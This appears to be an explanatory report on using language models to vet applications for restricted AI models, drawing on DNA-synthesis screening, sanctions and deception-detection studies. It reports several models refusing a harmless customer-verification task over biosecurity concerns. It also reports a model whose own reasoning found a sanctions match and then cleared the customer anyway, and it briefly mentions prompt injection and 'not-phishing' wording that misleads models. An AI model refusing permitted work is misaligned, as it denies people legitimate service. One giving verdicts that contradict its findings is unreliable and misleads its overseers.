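# Using language models to judge the risk of requests for access to other AI systems

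## What an access request is and what the judging model has to decide

Anyone with an account can use most commercial AI models. But developers restrict some models, and some abilities of otherwise public models, to applicants they have vetted, mainly in cybersecurity and biology. An application of this kind is an access request, and the system the applicant wants to use is the governed model. A developer could have another language model, the judging model, do some or all of the work of reading, checking and answering requests. It would read an application file containing the form, the attached documents and any search results about the applicant. How far anyone can rely on the judging model depends on which parts of the work it does, because some parts are much harder than others.

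### Why developers restrict some models

The usual reason is dual use. The abilities that help a security team find and fix a flaw also help an attacker exploit it, as Anthropic wrote in *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). Anthropic therefore blocks most cyber work on its generally available Claude models and lifts some of the blocks for security professionals it has vetted. For six months it did this through two programmes. Project Glasswing gave organizations that secure critical software access to Claude Mythos, Anthropic's most cyber-capable family of models, while an older Cyber Verification Program loosened the safeguards on other models. On 6 October 2026 Anthropic merged the two into one programme with three tiers. Its help page, *Cyber Verification Program*, lists the terms.

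| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | Users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming reported flaws | Organizations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorized penetration testing, exploit development | Organizations | Up to 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorized testing of critical infrastructure such as power grids; research into the most severe techniques | Organizations | Up to 25 | None |

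Penetration testing means attacking a client's systems, with the client's permission, to find weak points. An exploit is code that takes advantage of a weak point.

Withholding these models also does harm. Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, according to the Reuters report in Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026). The number comes from Anthropic and is based on a survey of some of the partners, but even if only a fraction of it is right, turning away an honest defender would be a serious loss.

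OpenAI runs a similar scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber, which it now offers under the name Daybreak. Daybreak Blue covers defensive work such as malware analysis, and Daybreak Red covers advanced security assessments and is open only to organizations. OpenAI weighs factors including identity, risk, intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more widely, so it considers the good an applicant could do as well as the danger. OpenAI acknowledges on its *Request Daybreak Access* form that these measures will not prevent all misuse, and it relies on other safeguards alongside them.

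In biology, the worry is that a model could help someone design a dangerous pathogen. When OpenAI launched GPT-Rosalind, its model for life-sciences research, in April 2026, it limited access to organizations with legitimate research and strong security controls. The initial customers included Amgen, Moderna and the Allen Institute, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026). Since September, eligible organizations anywhere in the world have been able to apply, according to OpenAI's update to *Introducing GPT-Rosalind-5.5* (2026).

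For part of June 2026, the US government helped decide who could use some new AI models. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol to roughly 20 customers approved by the Trump administration, according to *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers* (2026), an Associated Press story that ABC News published. Earlier that month, Anthropic had taken Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline, days after releasing them, to comply with a directive that barred foreign nationals from using them. Neither restriction lasted. OpenAI now offers GPT-5.6 Sol with standard safeguards to users without special approval, and by October Anthropic listed Fable 5.1 among its generally available models. Rules like these leave a judging model little to decide, because a ban on foreign nationals depends on a single fact about each user, and a government list settles who gets access before anyone reads an application.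 The companies' own programmes involve much more open questions.

The ideas behind such programmes predate them. Kembery and co-authors proposed in 2024 that access decisions follow a written procedure, and Ee and colleagues argued in *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) that defenders should get AI abilities that others do not. A written procedure would give a judging model criteria to apply and let its overseers check the verdict against them. Favouring defenders is harder to put into practice because the reviewer must be able to tell defenders from attackers, and both may ask for exactly the same thing.

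### One application from start to finish

Larch Security, a fictional applicant, is a twelve-person penetration-testing firm in Tbilisi, Georgia. It registered as a company three years ago. Two of its testers hold recognized certificates in offensive security, its website describes its services, and it can show a redacted report on a test it did for a bank last spring. Its client list also includes a public agency that it does not name. Larch wants a model with exploit writing unblocked, which at Anthropic means Red Team Access.

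First, the employee who applies shows a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie, and the firm supplies its legal name, address and registration number. Persona, an outside company, collects and holds the ID and selfie under rules that Anthropic sets.

Larch then describes its work and how it will use Claude. The wording matters because approval covers only the uses it describes. *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), an email Anthropic sent to one successful applicant in September, limits the approval to the uses the applicant had described and reserves Anthropic's right to narrow or revoke it.

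A testing firm can qualify with one strong piece of evidence, such as an industry accreditation or a recent credit for a flaw in the public CVE catalogue. Larch has none of these, so Anthropic asks it for four things together: a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers, and a redacted report, statement of work or client reference from the past twelve months. Anthropic wants links that it can check independently, and warns that a screenshot or a LinkedIn profile is usually not enough. Larch must also attest to its security controls, including staff background checks and the use of company-controlled devices, so this part of the file rests on Larch's word.

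An individual's application can require much less. The German security blogger Sebastian van de Meer (2026) writes in *Anthropic Cyber Verification Program* that he applied shortly before the tiers were introduced. He showed his ID, answered a few questions about his work, and offered his blog and public profiles as evidence.

During the review, Larch may receive Defense Access if it qualifies for that tier. Meeting every item on the list does not guarantee the higher tier. In October, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* page also listed reasons an organization might not get access, which the current version omits. Two of them could apply to Larch. Anthropic considered the legal environment in which an organization operates, including the risk that someone could divert the abilities or compel access to them, and it was more cautious with firms that mainly serve military, intelligence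 or law-enforcement customers. Larch's address is relevant to the first reason and its unnamed agency to the second, but nothing in the file settles whether either applies.

Larch receives the decision, or a request for more information, by email. If it is rejected, it can reapply after seven days. Approval covers only work on the firm's own code and systems. To use the model for clients, Larch must apply separately for each service, with a target turnaround of about a week. Under the managed-service terms, clients may receive only finished results that Larch's staff have reviewed.

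Anthropic monitors users after they enroll. It requires them to let it retain their data, with some exemptions, and by default requires human review of automated safety flags. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* that, for customers whose data it does not keep, Anthropic has begun testing a system that looks for misuse spread across many requests while the conversations stay in the customer's own cloud. Extortion, election interference and the mass destruction of data remain prohibited in every tier.

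### Who or what does the reviewing

Anthropic vets every applicant for Specialized Access together with the US government, the only outside reviewer it names. For the other tiers, Anthropic does not say whether a person or a model reads the file. Its Safeguards Team signed the September approval email, and van de Meer also named that team as the reviewer of his application, but the team may use any mix of staff and software.

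OpenAI is more explicit about who reviews access requests in biology than in cybersecurity. On its *Request access* form for the GPT-Rosalind preview, the company promised that a member of its team would review each submission. Its Daybreak page says only that OpenAI reviews requests before enabling access. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* reports that the identity check was automated when the cyber programme began in February 2026, but this does not establish who or what assesses an applicant's description of how they will use the model. If someone fails the identity check, support staff can neither override the result nor give details of the checks behind it. At least once, OpenAI removed access from a number of individual Daybreak Blue accounts after correcting a technical issue in its verification process, and asked those affected to apply again.

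Neither company's cyber programme page states whether a language model judges applications. Long waiting times are a practical reason to use one. According to Anthropic, an earlier version of the help page gave applicants a target of two business days. In early October, with the new tiers in place, the target was seven business days, and Red Team reviews now take more than two weeks because of high demand.

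All of this evidence comes from real access programmes, so it applies directly to access requests. But it only describes procedure, and a thorough procedure can still pick the wrong people. Neither programme page gives a rate of false approvals (granting access to someone who misuses it) or false denials (refusing someone who would not have misused it). Evidence of accuracy comes mostly from other kinds of screening.

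### Four jobs for a judging model

"Assess this application" sounds like one task. It contains at least four.

A judging model could gather facts and check them, which is called verification. For example, it could look up whether the Georgian company register lists Larch, whether the two certificates exist, and whether the people who hold them work at Larch. A study of orders for synthetic DNA has tested language models on a closely related task.

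Predicting downstream use, meaning what Larch does with the governed model after access is granted, is different from checking the file. Every statement in the file can be true while one of the twelve employees plans to sell exploits on the side. The judging model answers with a risk score, its stated probability that the applicant will misuse the governed model. Ideally the scores would be calibrated, so that of all the applicants who receive a score of 2 per cent, about 2 in 100 go on to misuse access. Calibration is difficult to check because a developer never sees what refused applicants would have done, and among those it approves it sees only the misuse it detects. For the same reasons, it can hardly know the base rate, the share of all applicants who would misuse access.

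A severity rating measures how wrong or harmful a use would be if it happened, regardless of how likely it is. A Larch tester might misuse access by probing one server more than the contract allows, or by selling a working exploit to an extortion gang. Checking a register or waiting to see what happens would not rank these two uses, because the severity rating is partly a moral judgement.

The last job is deciding, which requires the other three and a view of how much harm each kind of mistake does. Suppose the risk score for Larch is 2 per cent, and count the harm of wrongly refusing an honest firm as 1. If misuse would be 100 times as harmful, approval has an expected harm of 0.02 × 100 = 2 and refusal has an expected harm of 0.98 × 1 = 0.98, so the developer should refuse. If misuse would be only 10 times as harmful, with the same facts and risk score, the expected harm of approval falls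 to 0.2 and the developer should approve. In practice, a developer can also grant a lower tier, ask for more documents or choose deferral, which means passing the case to a human.

A developer that asks its judging model only for "approve" or "deny" gets all four answers combined into one word. If Larch is refused, nobody can tell whether the model failed to find a certificate, predicted a crime, judged exploit writing indefensible or marked Larch down for its address, and each of those errors needs a different fix.

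All four jobs differ from filtering prompts. Before van de Meer applied, an automated classifier flagged his session as cyber-related, the model broke off its answer and a weaker model took over. A filter like this checks the text of each request, and a mistake interrupts the user's session. A judging model has to assess a person or a firm before any use has taken place, largely from what the applicant chose to submit, and one wrong approval can loosen the filter for months of work. The two are connected, since approval in these programmes largely consists of changing what the filter blocks. But a classifier's measured error rate on prompts doesn't show how well a judging model would handle Larch's file.

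## Checking whether the applicant's claims are true

Claims are easiest to check when someone other than the applicant keeps a record of them. Larch Security's registration and its testers' certificates, for example, should both appear in records held outside the firm. But no record can show how Larch will use the model in the future, so verifying every claim in its file wouldn't establish good intent.

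Companies that make synthetic DNA have dealt with this problem for longer than AI companies have. A few of the genetic sequences they build to order, known as sequences of concern, could help a buyer make a dangerous pathogen. Carter, Boldrini and Alexanian (2026), in *Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis*, compared four policies from 2024: one each from the US and UK governments, an industry consortium and the International Organization for Standardization. Under all four, companies should verify every customer's identity. For sequences of concern, they should also check whether the customer is a legitimate researcher and has a legitimate use for the particular sequence.

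Records can establish who an applicant is and much of whether they are legitimate. Their intended use is harder to check, partly because customers ordering synthetic DNA often describe it only as "research purposes". IBBIS, a Geneva non-profit whose order forms Carter and colleagues describe, therefore also asks for evidence such as a biosafety officer's signature, past papers or grants. Many companies do much less. According to *Competitive Compliance* (2026), a report from the US advocacy group ARI, no general US rule requires screening, and experts estimate that 20 per cent of synthetic DNA orders go unscreened.

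### A test on 41 buyers of synthetic DNA

The closest direct evidence on how well language models verify applicants comes from this industry. Acelas, Palya and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening*, wanted to know whether models could make customer checks cheaper. They cite an estimate that, once an order contains a sequence of concern, checking the customer costs about £73 and checking the sequence 53 pence. They gave five models a web search tool and five tasks for each customer:

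- confirm that the customer currently works at the institution they name;
- confirm that the institution is a genuine life-sciences organization;
- confirm that the customer's email domain belongs to it;
- look for the customer and the institution on sanctions and export-control lists;
- find papers, patents or other work related to the order.

For the first four tasks, the model had to answer "flag", "no flag" or "undetermined".

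The 41 customers were real researchers, but the orders were simulated. Sixteen were academics who had worked on sequences of concern, and 11 came from companies where they or their colleagues had done so. Seven worked on harmless sequences, so a careful screener should have noticed that their orders didn't fit their backgrounds. The last seven belonged to academic institutions on the US government's Consolidated Screening List of restricted parties. Twelve of the 41 were in China, seven in Europe or Australia, six in the US and 16 elsewhere.

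Each model did the work twice, once with web search alone and once with four more tools, making ten configurations. One of the added tools searched the Consolidated Screening List, another searched the biomedical database Europe PMC, and two read ORCID, a registry of researchers. For comparison, two human experts divided the 41 profiles between them and had about half an hour for each.

The best configuration, Gemini 2.5 Pro with all the tools, gave the right answer on 90.2 per cent of the flag decisions, compared with 89.0 per cent for the humans. The gap is about two of the 164 decisions, four for each of 41 customers. The humans beat only two of the ten configurations. The team also graded whether the cited sources were independent of the customer, whether they supported the claims and whether the work found was relevant. Averaged over all the measures, Gemini passed 89.8 per cent of the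 tests and the humans 79.7 per cent.

The cost difference was much larger, at $1.18 per customer with Gemini and $14.04 without it. Gemini's own work cost 10 cents. The other $1.08 paid for a person to read its report and decide what to do with the order, which is 72 seconds of work at the $54 an hour that the team assumed. The saving therefore depends on the reviewer trusting the report enough to decide that quickly. The study didn't measure how many of the model's mistakes a reviewer would catch in that time.

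The specialized tools had a mixed effect. The best configuration was Gemini 2.5 Pro with the tools, and the worst was the same model without them, at 83.7 per cent. The tools helped most with sanctions, because web searches rarely reach the lists themselves. But models with the tools also searched the web less, so they missed patents and news reports about researchers in industry. A model judging cybersecurity requests could easily make the same mistake. If it has a tool for searching the CVE catalogue, it may stop looking for the conference talk or press report that would have confirmed a small firm's work.

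The team also classified a sample of 126 wrong flag decisions, most of them by models.

| Kind of error | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Departing from the criteria | 40% | Treating a biology department as outside the life sciences because its university is on a sanctions list |
| Failed search | 26% | Missing a researcher's move to another institution |
| Missing or incomplete answer | 21% | An output that breaks off |
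| Ambiguous case | 11% | An email address at a domain the company recently gave up |
| Misreading a source | 1% | Assuming that two nearby organizations are connected |

The last row is encouraging, because language models are known for distorting facts. About 15 per cent of responses contained some inaccuracy, but it rarely changed the flag. Most departures from the criteria came from a few recurring misunderstandings that clearer instructions could address, so they should be fairly easy to reduce. Clearer instructions won't help as much with failed searches.

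Results varied by region. When models checked the email domains of customers in China, they missed a flag they should have raised in 15.0 per cent of checks, compared with under 5 per cent elsewhere. Most of these customers were reputable researchers with personal email addresses, which the study's criteria told screeners to flag. It isn't clear that flagging them would have been better. DNA companies told Carter and colleagues that legitimate researchers in parts of sub-Saharan Africa often use personal addresses, even at well-established universities, so a strict email rule burdens honest applicants more in some countries than in others. For US customers, models missed a flag on affiliation in 10 per cent of checks and raised a false one in another 10 per cent, but there were only six such customers.

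### How much the comparison with humans can bear

The two human experts coauthored the study. One had spent more than a year developing tools and standards for this kind of screening, and the other builds compliance software, but neither was a professionally trained screener. They worked from an earlier version of instructions that the team had refined to suit the models. Acelas and colleagues acknowledge that trained screeners would probably do better, especially on ambiguous cases.

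The lead author graded the flag decisions and could often tell from the style whether a model or a person had written an answer. This matters more because the authors had a stake in the result. In a grant proposal, *AI to screen DNA orders*, Acelas wrote that the main goal of building such tools was to make regulation easier by showing that screening could be cheap. Another coauthor works at Aclid, which sells screening software. The numbers may still be right, but they would be more convincing if the grader hadn't known the source of each answer. The lead author also built the answer key by reading the screeners' answers and checking their sources, so the key could lack any fact that every screener missed.

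Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, graded the other measures. Its grades agreed with a human check 83 per cent of the time, compared with the 63 per cent expected by chance. Gemini 2.5 Flash belongs to the same family as the best-performing model, but the worst-performing configuration also used a Gemini model, which makes a simple bias towards that family less likely.

With only 41 customers, the study could reliably detect a difference in flag accuracy only if it was at least roughly 10 to 14 percentage points. A model eight points less accurate than the experts could easily have been statistically indistinguishable from them. In a programme with 1,000 applicants and four checks on each, that model would give 320 more wrong answers than the experts.

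The choice of customers probably raised everyone's scores. The team needed to know the right answers, so it picked people with papers, patents or other public traces. Technicians, students and employees of new companies often have none, and Larch is more like them than like a published virologist. But all five models are now more than a year old, and current ones may well search better. Today's models could therefore do better or worse than 90 per cent on a firm like Larch, so the figure is a poor forecast.

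The study also did not test the decision to ship or reject an order, which it recommends leaving to humans. Its results support using models to collect facts for a reviewer, and it suggests extending the method to applicants for AI models with biological capabilities. *Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) likewise proposes three tiers of customer checks for biological AI tools. The evidence should apply fairly well to these applicants, since many would be the same kind of scientist. It applies less well to penetration testers, who seldom publish their work and often promise their clients secrecy.

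No independent team appears to have repeated the test. The British start-up safely.bio announced in 2026 that its Verify software had outperformed the best public tool. The study it promised doesn't seem to be out, and it was still looking for DNA companies to run pilots. The blog post *AI-Assisted Customer Screening for DNA Synthesis Orders* (2026) notes that Acelas's team has released its own screening software, Cliver. Several established DNA companies have told the team they are exploring such tools. Error rates from real orders would be more useful than another set from simulated orders, but so far nobody seems to have published any.

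### Models that refuse to check

Acelas and colleagues excluded several models that frequently refused the task over biosecurity concerns, including OpenAI's GPT-5, o1 and o3 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The older Claude Sonnet 4 didn't have this problem, so a newer model isn't necessarily more usable. The task was fairly harmless, since it only involved looking up a scientist's employer, email domain and papers, but the order named material from a dangerous pathogen, which probably triggered the refusals.

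When the judging model refuses to assess an application, the developer learns nothing about the applicant. If the surrounding software counts the empty answer as a flag, an honest vaccine researcher looks suspicious because of the model's own safeguards. If the software counts it as no flag, an application can pass without review. It is safer for the software to record that the model refused and send the case to a human.

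This would affect cybersecurity too. Larch's application file discusses exploit writing and an authorized attack on a bank. Anthropic allows work such as secure code review and patching on its generally available models, but warns that its safety classifiers may interrupt other work, such as exploit validation. A developer can lift such blocks for its own judging model, but it should measure refusals on realistic files first. Refusals are likely to be most common on files that describe the most dangerous work, where careful reading matters most.

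### The wrong PathoSense

The study also included a small test of deception, with a fabricated customer adapted from a profile by the Engineering Biology Research Consortium, a US non-profit. This customer claimed to work at "PathoSense Labs", with a website at pathosense.org. A legitimate Belgian biotech company uses pathosense.com. All ten configurations caught most of the profile's warning signs, but eight treated the two companies as the same. Most of the models found accurate information about the Belgian company and used it as evidence that the fake one was legitimate.

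Checking sources more carefully wouldn't necessarily prevent this error, because every fact in the report could be true and well sourced but describe someone else. All ten configurations faced the same fabricated customer, so "8 of 10" shows that the weakness was common among these models, but not how often impostors in general would succeed. Still, an attacker needs only a web address and can try again with another.

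Language models are very good at deciding whether two ordinary records describe the same person or company. *OpenSanctions Pairs* (Smith, Sesodia and colleagues, 2026) tested this on records from sanctions lists, company registers and similar sources, checking the answers against human analysts' judgements. It measured performance by F1, which combines the share of claimed matches that are right with the share of true matches found. GPT-4o scored 99.0 per cent, compared with 91.3 per cent for the rule-based system already in use. However, a program that always answered "same" would score 87.0 per cent. The study didn't cover people who deliberately disguise themselves.

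Its standard prompt told models to look for contradictions and to answer "same" if they found none. That makes sense for sanctions, where overlooking a listed person is the worse mistake, but it would be dangerous for PathoSense, because the impostor wants to be matched to the real company. When a match would help the applicant, the judging model should require positive evidence that the record belongs to them, such as confirmation from the real company through contact details that don't come from the application. Even an official company number isn't enough. *Constraining the Commit Boundary* (2026) points out that a valid Legal Entity Identifier, a code that identifies a company worldwide, doesn't prove that a particular mention of the company refers to the code's holder.

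An applicant's description of itself deserves little weight. *ClaimMirage* (Chiba, Nakano and Koide, 2026) found that adding words such as "not-phishing" to a suspicious web address could make models much less likely to raise an alert. Commands hidden in a web page or document, known as prompt injection, are a separate danger.

Humans also rely on names they know. NIST, the US standards agency, placed twelve orders for DNA containing viral sequences, including fragments from the smallpox virus, and three went through without any follow-up. Its page *Biosecurity for Synthetic Nucleic Acid Sequences* gives several possible reasons, including that the company recognized NIST as a legitimate customer. If so, the company was right about who the customer was, but someone pretending to be NIST might also have avoided follow-up.

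### Sanctions checks

Checking an applicant against a sanctions list seems like the most mechanical part of verification. *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?* (Huyut, 2026) tested how language models handle this task, using 12,200 invented bank customers, some based on real people on the UK and EU lists. Conventional software raised an alert whenever a customer's name resembled a listed one, and three models then applied a written policy to either clear the alert or pass it to an investigator.

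The models saved a lot of work by sending only 0.6 to 16.9 innocent customers per 1,000 to an investigator, compared with 24.4 for a simple rule based on birth dates. But they cleared 1.5 to 2.2 per cent of the listed people who had triggered an alert. The simple rule appeared to do about as badly until Huyut found that the test data contained 21 listed people with faulty birth dates. Without those 21, the rule missed nobody, while the models still missed about 2 per cent.

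One model, qwen3.8-flash-next, often concluded correctly that the name and birth date fitted the listed person, but then cleared the customer anyway. A reviewer who read only its reasons would have missed the error. GLM-5.3 did not go on to the main test because it gave usable answers to only 59 per cent of alerts in the pilot. Huyut advises letting ordinary software compare the dates, checking automatically that each verdict agrees with the model's own findings, and having humans review a sample of the cleared cases, since any listed person the model missed would be among them.

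All of this comes from banking, but an access programme can use the same kind of lists and has birth dates from applicants' IDs. The name-matching software used in the first stage found only 69 per cent of listed people whose Arabic names appeared in Turkish spelling, and a model can't assess matches that the software misses. Larch's employees have names usually written in Georgian script, which the test didn't include, so a developer would need to check how well its own software handles it.

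### What a judging model could confirm about Larch

| Larch's claim | Where to look | What a match leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| It registered three years ago | The Georgian company register | Whether the applicant really represents that company |
| Two testers hold certificates | The certificate issuers | Whether both still work at Larch |
| It sells penetration tests | Its website, conference programmes, press reports | How much of this comes from Larch itself |
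| It tested a bank last spring | The redacted report, then the bank | Whether the report is genuine, unless the bank confirms it |
| It has a public agency as a client | Possibly public contracts, but Larch doesn't name the agency | Which agency it is and what Larch does for it |
| It checks its staff's backgrounds and controls their devices | No public source | Whether it really does, unless someone audits the firm |

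The checks at the top of the table are routine. OpenAI, for example, may already compare an organization's details with official business or tax records. Those checks catch an applicant who invents a company, but they reveal little about the work Larch does.

The bank report is much better evidence of that work but much harder to check. Larch has removed the details that would identify the bank's systems, and perhaps the bank's name. A judging model can look for inconsistencies in what remains, but a competent forger would avoid them. So someone has to ask the bank, using a phone number or address from the bank's own website. Acelas and colleagues didn't test models on requesting further information from people, so their accuracy figures don't cover this step.

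Larch's description of how it will use the model has no row in the table because it describes future use, which can't be confirmed yet. A language model can check whether the plan fits the firm's size, services and past work, though a plan that fits could still be a lie. If a twelve-person testing firm asked for help attacking power grids and its file showed no client that needed such work, the mismatch would be a good reason to ask questions.

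### When the search finds nothing

Suppose the judging model searches for Larch's work at the bank and finds nothing. How suspicious is that? It depends on how often an honest firm's search would also come up empty. Imagine that 2 in 100 applicants who make such a claim are lying, and that a search finds nothing for 90 per cent of the liars and 60 per cent of the honest firms, since banks rarely announce who tests their security. After an empty search, the probability of a lie is

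(0.02 × 0.9) ÷ (0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.6) ≈ 0.03.

If a search finds no record of the test a firm says it did for a bank, the probability that the firm is lying might rise from 2 per cent to 3. But the search might instead find a contradiction, such as a statement from the bank that another firm did the test. If that happens with 40 per cent of liars and 1 per cent of honest firms, the probability of a lie rises from 2 per cent to about 45. These figures are invented, but they show why a judging model shouldn't treat "not found" and "contradicted" as the same result.

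Some missing records are much more informative. Almost every honest company appears in its country's company register, so if Larch doesn't, either the model has the wrong spelling or Larch has a serious problem. A useful report would therefore include where the model looked and whether an honest applicant would normally appear there.

In the study by Acelas and colleagues, screeners used the same "flag" for a concern they had identified and for information they couldn't find. A model could therefore score well while treating a researcher with no web page like one on a sanctions list. Acelas and colleagues warn that relying on public records could disadvantage early-career researchers, new companies and people in poorer countries.

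A missing record shouldn't count as a pass either. *PEN-STACK* (2026) describes software for AI agents that design DNA, with a biosecurity screen that reads only certain fields of a design. If those fields contain nothing it can check, the screen returns "unassessed", marks the design as not cleared and lists the fields to fill in. Marking gaps also leaves a model less room to make up answers. The system in *A Multi-Agent Orchestration Framework for Venture Capital Due Diligence* (2026) uses commercial databases when official company data is unavailable, and is designed to show gaps instead of invented answers.

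Some legitimate applicants don have the usual document and need another way to support their claims. An early IBBIS form called for formal biosafety approval from every established institution, but reviewers pointed out that some highly reputable laboratories have no formal approval process. The current form accepts other evidence. For an unfamiliar institution, it recommends confirming at least two things from a list that includes legal registration, biosafety training and official certification. Carter and colleagues want international standards to work similarly, with fixed rules about what a company must prove but more freedom in which documents it can use.

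For Larch, the judging model's report might show that the company register and both certificates match Larch's claims. It might also show that a search found no public trace of the bank test, though none would be expected, and that the agency can't be checked without a name. The developer could then ask Larch for a contact at the bank and the name of the agency. If Larch has promised the agency secrecy, it could name another client instead.

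## Predicting what the applicant will do with the model

Even if the bank confirms Larch's test and every other checkable claim turns out to be true, the judging model still has to estimate what Larch will do with access. "Will Larch misuse the model?" is too vague to score, because it doesn't specify who counts as Larch, how long to wait or what counts as misuse. A better question is "If the developer grants Larch Red Team Access today, what is the probability that within twelve months someone will use Larch's accounts to attack a system without its owner's permission?"

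In general, the risk score should be the probability that this applicant, given this access for this period, causes a defined harm:

risk score = P(defined harm within the period | application file, access granted)

The wording of the question affects the answer. "Someone uses Larch's accounts" includes a thief who steals a tester's password, so Larch's security matters as well as its honesty. Scoring a whole organization also makes large ones look riskier. If each user independently had a 0.2 per cent chance of causing the harm in a year, the chance that at least one would cause it is about 2.4 per cent for Larch's twelve employees and 14 per cent for a firm with 75 users, the most that Red Team Access allows. The people at the larger firm are no less trustworthy, and they probably do more useful work with the model, so a developer should allow for size before comparing scores.

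Listing what someone could do with a technology is a different task from predicting what they will do, and language models were already good at it in 2024. In *ExploreGen*, Herdel, Šćepanović and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 for realistic uses of facial recognition, and its list covered 96 per cent of the uses they had found in the research literature. Such a list can help a developer define the harms it wants to predict. But it would look much the same for Larch as for any other testing firm, so it can't show which firm is dangerous.

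### Reading intent from an application

Most of the evidence about Larch's intentions comes from Larch, which wants a low risk score. Even an honest statement can go out of date. A tester might leave and a less careful one take over the account, or the firm might lose its best client and accept work it would once have turned down.

Research on detecting lies from text gives little reason to expect that a language model could tell when an applicant is lying about its plans. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026) reviews 25 years of this research and puts average accuracy at 74.4 per cent when half the statements were lies. Large language models did about one percentage point worse than older statistical methods, but only 12 of the reports in that comparison used them, so the review doesn't show what today's best models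 can do. Accuracy also fell by about five percentage points when researchers tested a classifier on a different dataset from the one they had trained it on, and a developer would likewise have to use its classifier on new data.

Most applicants are presumably honest, which makes the task harder. When 90 per cent of statements belonged to one class, average accuracy was 83.6 per cent, below the 90 per cent achieved by always guessing the larger class. If the larger class is honest statements, the classifier makes about 16 mistakes per 100 statements. At most ten of these can be missed lies, so at least six are honest statements classified as lies.

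A careful applicant would also tell very few lies. *When lies are mostly truthful* (2025) tested models on mostly true statements that contained some lies. The best model reached only 64 per cent accuracy. *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (2025) used arguments that could be factually accurate even when their writers didn't believe them, and models that had done well on other datasets performed near chance. Language models tended to call most of the texts truthful, partly because they treated factual correctness as a sign of sincerity. Asking them to reason step by step led them to call too many deceptive instead.

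That error would be particularly damaging in an access programme. Larch's registration and certificates are easy to confirm, and confirming them may make a judging model more likely to accept the one statement it can't check, Larch's account of what it plans to do. The people in these studies were mostly writing reviews, stories or arguments, and few had as much at stake as an applicant for a restricted model. The exact percentages therefore won't carry over, but a false plan in an otherwise accurate file will probably still be hard to spot.

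Models can respond to intent when the text reveals it. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) tests this by keeping the task the same and changing only whether the prompt expresses a benign, ambiguous or malicious purpose. The test is useful for models that answer ordinary users, but an attacker applying for access would write the benign version.

### The outcomes nobody sees

A developer could test a judging model on old applications by checking whether the model picks out the applicants who later misused their access. But the developer can only check this for applicants it approved, because those it refused never had access to misuse.

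Suppose human reviewers approved 900 of 1,000 applications and refused the other 100. The developer now runs a judging model on the same applications. For simplicity, assume that the developer has detected every case of misuse among the 900 approved.

| Reviewers' decision | Judging model's verdict | Applicants | Misusers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | Approve | 892 | 3 |
| Approved | Refuse | 8 | 6 |
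| Refused | Refuse | 40 | Unknown |
| Refused | Approve | 60 | Unknown |

The model is right about 895 of the 900 applicants whose outcomes are known, or 99.4 per cent, and it would have stopped six of the nine misusers.

But if the developer let the model decide, it would also approve the 60 applicants in the last row. If none of them would misuse access, the model would approve 3 misusers among 952 applicants, or 0.3 per cent. If all 60 would, it would approve 63 misusers, or 6.6 per cent. The developer can't tell from the old files which figure is closer to the truth. Perhaps the reviewers were too cautious about the 60, or they noticed something on a phone call that they didn't record.

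Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes encountering this problem while consulting for a company that made very small loans. The company could use repayment records to check the AI's judgment when it would have refused a loan that the loan officers approved. It had no such records for applicants the officers had refused, so it couldn't check whether the AI would have been right to approve them. The uncertainty grows with the share of applicants whom humans refused and the AI would approve, which is 60 in 1,000 in the table.

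Training a model on approved cases causes a related problem. As *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) explains, the model learns how likely an outcome is among people a human approved, which can differ from its likelihood among all applicants. If reviewers had approved new firms only when a trusted client recommended them, the data would show new firms behaving well. A model trained without data on the recommendations might then approve every new firm. More data of the same kind might not help. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives a simple example where a rule accepts only one type of person and only one outcome is observed, so the resulting records never show a reason to change the rule.

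As a partial solution, the developer could run a randomized trial, assigning each application at random to reviewers with or without the judging model's help. Both groups would receive about the same number of would-be misusers, so if the assisted reviewers approve fewer of them, they must have refused more. D'Amour explains that this comparison doesn't require knowing what the refused applicants would have done. For a model deciding alone, a trial can only narrow the range of possible answers.

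Even this trial would need a lot of applicants. If 1 per cent would misuse access, each group of 1,000 would contain about ten misusers. If five of them were approved in one group and ten in another, the difference could easily be due to chance.

The table is also too optimistic, because an AI developer may never learn that an approved user sold an exploit, whereas a lender finds out when a borrower stops paying. If the developer detects one misuser in three, the nine in the table represent 27 actual misusers, and the other 18 are counted as honest users. A judging model that scores well on such data may have learned mainly to recognize people who get caught.

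### From public events to one applicant

Language models do have a strong record on another kind of prediction. In forecasting tournaments, people and AI systems give probabilities for public events and are scored once the outcomes are known. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The gap was about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. But four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot, and a team of all 274 bots did much worse than the team of the ten best, so a developer can't assume that any system it sets up will forecast this well.

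Results from ForecastBench, another forecasting test, are similar. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) found several systems statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with an exceptional forecasting record. The most recent human forecasts date from 2024, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment that becomes less reliable with time. Some questions are about regularly published data, where models have the advantage that they can look up many figures. Others come from prediction markets and often require judgement about one-off events. By July 2026 one system, from Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters on the market questions too.

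This suggests that language models can do more than extend trends. But the skill may not carry over to Larch, because the two tasks differ in several important ways.

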